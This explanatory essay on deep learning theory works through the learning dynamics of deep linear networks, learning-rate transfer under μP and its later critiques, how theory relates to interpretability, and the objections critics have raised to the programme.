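For one pattern, let $a$ be the strength of its connection into the hidden layer and $b$ the strength of its connection out. The network then represents the pattern with strength $ab$, and training reduces the error $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$. With very small steps, the weights change at the rates

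$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab),$$

where $\tau$ is larger for smaller learning rates. Each connection grows in proportion to the other, so when both are tiny, neither grows much.

Let $u = ab$. By the product rule, $u$ changes at the rate $a\,\tfrac{db}{dt} + b\,\tfrac{da}{dt}$, which equals $(a^2 + b^2)(s - ab)/\tau$. If $a$ and $b$ start equal they stay equal, so $a^2 + b^2 = 2u$ and

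$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u).$$

Growth is slow at first because $u$ is small, and slow at the end because $s - u$ is small. Starting from $u_0$, the full curve is

$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0},$$

and the pattern reaches half its final strength at

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0} - 1\right).$$

The network learns strong patterns faster because the strength $s$ is in the denominator. In an invented example, the animal–plant pattern has a strength of 4, the canary–salmon pattern has a strength of 1, and both start at $u_0 = 0.001$ with $\tau = 1$.

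| Time | Animal–plant pattern learned | Canary–salmon pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The strong pattern is half learned at time 1.04 and the weak one at 3.45. Between those times, the network identifies a canary as an animal but barely distinguishes it from a salmon. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the same equations to model why children learn broad categories before narrow ones.

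This order depends on the network's depth as well as the data. In a one-layer linear network, each pattern follows $s(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$ if it starts from zero, so both would be half learned at time 0.69. The delay and the sudden rise come from multiplying two small quantities, as in Reddy's account of induction heads.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs and small starting weights that are already aligned with the patterns. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks with random starting weights, including one with a nonlinear function, on 32 items arranged in a family tree. The formula fitted reasonably well, but they warned that the fit for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem. Theories of modular addition with nonlinear neurons also predict that networks learn one frequency after another, which suggests that sequential learning extends beyond linear networks.

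Under these equations, $a^2 - b^2$ also stays constant during training, like a conserved quantity in physics. This follows from a symmetry, since doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the output unchanged. Theorists have found similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks. Ordinary training, which uses random batches of data, breaks these conservation laws slightly and in predictable ways.

### A learning rate that carries over to a larger model

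The programme's clearest practical success concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. A rate that is too low wastes computing power, and one that is too high makes training fail. Developers can't afford many trial runs of their largest model, but the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. In one experiment with a simple image classifier, the best rate shifted roughly tenfold as the network widened from 256 to 8,192 neurons per layer.

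Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived a remedy in 2021, called maximal update parameterisation, or μP. It is a set of rules for how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) explains the problem with a linear network that has one number as input, one number as output and $n$ hidden neurons:

$$f(x) = V^\top U x.$$

Under the usual rules, the numbers in $U$ start with a typical size of 1 and those in $V$ with a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes $V$ to $V + \theta U$ and $U$ to $U + \theta V$, where $\theta$ depends on the data and the error. For $x = 1$, the new output is

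$$(1 + \theta^2)\,V^\top U + \theta\,(U^\top U + V^\top V).$$

In the last bracket, $U^\top U$ comes from changing the last layer and $V^\top V$ from changing the first layer. $U^\top U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is about $n$, while $V^\top V$ is about 1. The last layer's contribution therefore grows with the network's width.

Lowering the whole network's learning rate to $1/n$ fixes the last layer but almost stops the first layer from learning. Under μP, the entries of $V$ start at about $1/n$ in size, and the learning rate is $1/n$ for the last layer and $n$ for the first. The last layer then contributes $\theta \cdot \tfrac{1}{n} \cdot n = \theta$, and the first contributes $\theta \cdot n \cdot \tfrac{1}{n} = \theta$, because $V^\top V$ is now about $1/n$. The table shows the effect of one step when $\theta$ is 0.1.

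| Rules | Last layer, $n$ = 100 | Last layer, $n$ = 10,000 | First layer, $n$ = 100 | First layer, $n$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, rate 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Usual, rate $1/n$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| μP | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The step has the same effect in both layers at both widths only under μP. A learning rate that works well for the narrow network under μP should therefore work roughly as well for the wide one.

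The middle row also illustrates a broader result: every scaling that lets a very wide network train without exploding produces either "lazy" or "rich" training. In lazy training, the hidden activations barely move from their random starting values, and the network behaves like linear regression on fixed features. In rich training, which μP produces, the hidden activations change and the network learns features. A purely lazy network would have no learned features for interpretability researchers to find.

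Language models usually train with Adam, a method that rescales each weight's update, so the rules for them differ from those in the example. The hidden matrices get a learning rate proportional to $1/n$, and the embeddings keep the same rate at every width. If the best rate at width 256 is 0.01, a model of width 4,096 should use 0.01 for its embeddings and 0.000625 for its hidden matrices.

*Tensor Programs V* reports a test on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to the large one. The tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The large model trained with these settings outperformed the original and was comparable to one twice its size. The copied settings may not account for all of the improvement, because the new model also used a different form of attention and higher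 numerical precision. On BERT-large, the copied settings reduced the test loss from 1.731 to 1.683, whereas copying settings without μP made training fail.

Developers have adopted the idea widely. *Weight Decay May Matter More than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several openly documented language models that used variants of it. The paper also reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that configuration files suggest xAI used μP for Grok-2.

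### What the theory of width leaves unexplained

Transfer is useful only if the small model is large enough for its best learning rate to have settled, but not so large that its performance has settled too, since then nobody would need the large model. *Tensor Programs V* shows that such sizes exist and calls this a theoretical puzzle, since the infinite-width argument doesn't explain why the learning rate settles first.

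Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer as the best learning rate approaching a positive constant as width grows, and describes earlier arguments for it as heuristic. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the proof covers linear networks. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives evidence for a possible answer to the puzzle, which is that a small part of the training path is nearly the same at every width and determines the best learning rate, while the rest keeps improving the loss. With Muon, a newer training method, the best rate was less stable, though in one test with GPT-2 the loss changed so little near the best rate that transfer still worked almost perfectly.

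A more basic problem is that one of μP's assumptions can fail early in training. An update changes a layer's output most when it is aligned with the layer's input. μP assumes that updates stay well aligned with the inputs while the weights, which start out random, do not. The ratio of update alignment to weight alignment should then grow with the square root of the width, so a network 16 times as wide needs updates a quarter the size relative to its weights. Kosson and colleagues measured this ratio while training Llama-type models and found that it soon fell to about 1 at every width. For most of training, the relative updates should therefore have been the same size in narrow and wide networks.

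Weight decay hides the error by shrinking the weights. It eventually makes the relative size of the updates proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides $\eta$ by 16. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the relative updates fall to a quarter of their size. If developers multiply $\lambda$ by 16, which several groups had already found to work better, the relative updates stay the same size. On this account, μP mostly gives wide networks a gentler start, and developers could largely replace it with a stronger warm-up, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training.

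*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) calls the existing theory inadequate and offers a different explanation. Kalra and Barkeshli identified four differences between μP and standard practice and tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all of μP's benefit came from giving the embeddings a high enough learning rate. When they changed only this in the standard set-up, hyperparameters transferred about as well as under μP.

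These two explanations are compatible. Kosson and colleagues questioned the rule that lowers the hidden layers' learning rate in proportion to width. Kalra and Barkeshli's comparison couldn't test that rule because their standard set-up already used it. Together, the two studies suggest that μP works in practice for reasons its derivation only partly captures. That is a poor result for a theory meant to proceed from first principles, although the rules remain useful.

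New architectures also need new derivations, which can be hard. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the rules for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values to save memory.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and add a third level, psychology, for the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. They expect interpretability to connect the other two levels. A theory of training would be too low-level to explain what a feature means, while interpretability is still mostly qualitative and relies on human judgement.

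Theory could help establish when interpretability's four assumptions of linearity, locality, sparsity and compositionality hold. The deep linear network shows what such a result might look like. Linearity holds because each pattern has its own direction in the hidden layer. But Saxe and colleagues found that the solution fixes these directions only up to an arbitrary rotation, so a pattern need not belong to particular neurons, and locality fails at the level of neurons. Sparsity holds only for the finer patterns. The canary–salmon direction is inactive for plants, but the animal–plant direction is active for all four living things, positively for animals and negatively for plants. Compositionality holds in a simple form, because the representation of a canary is the sum of its patterns.

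These conclusions don't carry over directly to real networks, because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately. Rotating the neurons therefore changes the result, and individual neurons may matter. Cammarata and the defenders of superposition disagree on this point, and no general theory yet settles it. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of "feature" among their ten open problems. They also ask whether sparse features and circuits might arise because training favours functions that are simple in some precise sense.

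Interpretability has so far contributed more to theory than it has gained from it. It has given theorists specific phenomena to explain, including induction heads, the Fourier features of modular addition, and the shapes that related features form in activation space. Older theory often assumed random, structureless data, whereas interpretability researchers study cases in which the structure of the data visibly shapes the mechanism. The help that theory could give interpretability is still mostly a hope. Attempts to guide experiments with theory have gone furthest in singular learning theory, which Simon and colleagues regard as pursuing the same goal with different tools, but the results described earlier are mixed.

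### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues anticipate several objections. They answer the complaint that theorists have already had decades to find a theory by arguing that today's networks are recent, experiments on them are cheap, and other sciences also took decades. They admit that explaining a large language model from first principles will be very hard. In the meantime, they expect partial theories to be useful, and point to scaling laws, μP, new training methods and techniques for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data.

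A critical reviewer on an AI safety forum found this case more convincing for the existence of some theory than for its breadth or usefulness. The reviewer argued that most of the work explains things experimenters already knew. Engineers had told the reviewer that such theories were useless for large language models. The main exception was hyperparameter scaling, but developers could have found those rules by experiment or with a toy model. The reviewer also argued that the simple toy models of superposition had been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to the sparse autoencoders that at least one leading laboratory uses.

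The reviewer's other main complaint was that the programme had become less ambitious. Even if it succeeds, it won't identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned, so nobody could use it alone to audit a model. This is a fair criticism of the paper's title but a weaker one of the programme, since Simon and colleagues leave the meaning of individual mechanisms to interpretability.

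A few days later, after more reading and conversations with colleagues, the reviewer took a milder view. The reviewer had credited μP to one exceptional researcher, but found that it grew out of earlier work on how signals travel through very wide random networks. So at least one line of theory had built on its own results and made predictions that experiments confirmed. The reviewer still thought a theory explaining why networks generalise, or which features they learn, was far from established.

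Another critic thought the theory was already sophisticated, and took its failure to connect with leading language models as evidence that the missing complexity lies in the data. The experiment with random labels partly supports this view, since changing only the labels turned a network that generalised into one that memorised. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because learning also depends on a tendency to favour some patterns over others, which comes from the network's architecture and training. Simon and colleagues reply that they need both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from it, and they count both as learning mechanics. In the linear network, for example, the data determine the strength of each pattern, and the training dynamics turn those strengths into the order in which the network learns the patterns. Nobody has an equally simple list of patterns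 for natural language.

Critics also object to the choice of coarse statistics. A short rhyme may be enough to get past a model's safeguards, and a quantity averaged over millions of weights would probably not reveal that weakness. Simon and colleagues accept that some questions need a finer level of description, but the theory in its present form offers little help to a safety researcher looking for such a rhyme.

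Others ask why people should build a theory if AI systems will soon understand themselves better than people can. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from people working with AI, and that human oversight requires an explanation people can follow. The second answer is a forecast and may be wrong. The third would still apply if AI systems produced the theory, because people would need to understand it before using it to check those systems.
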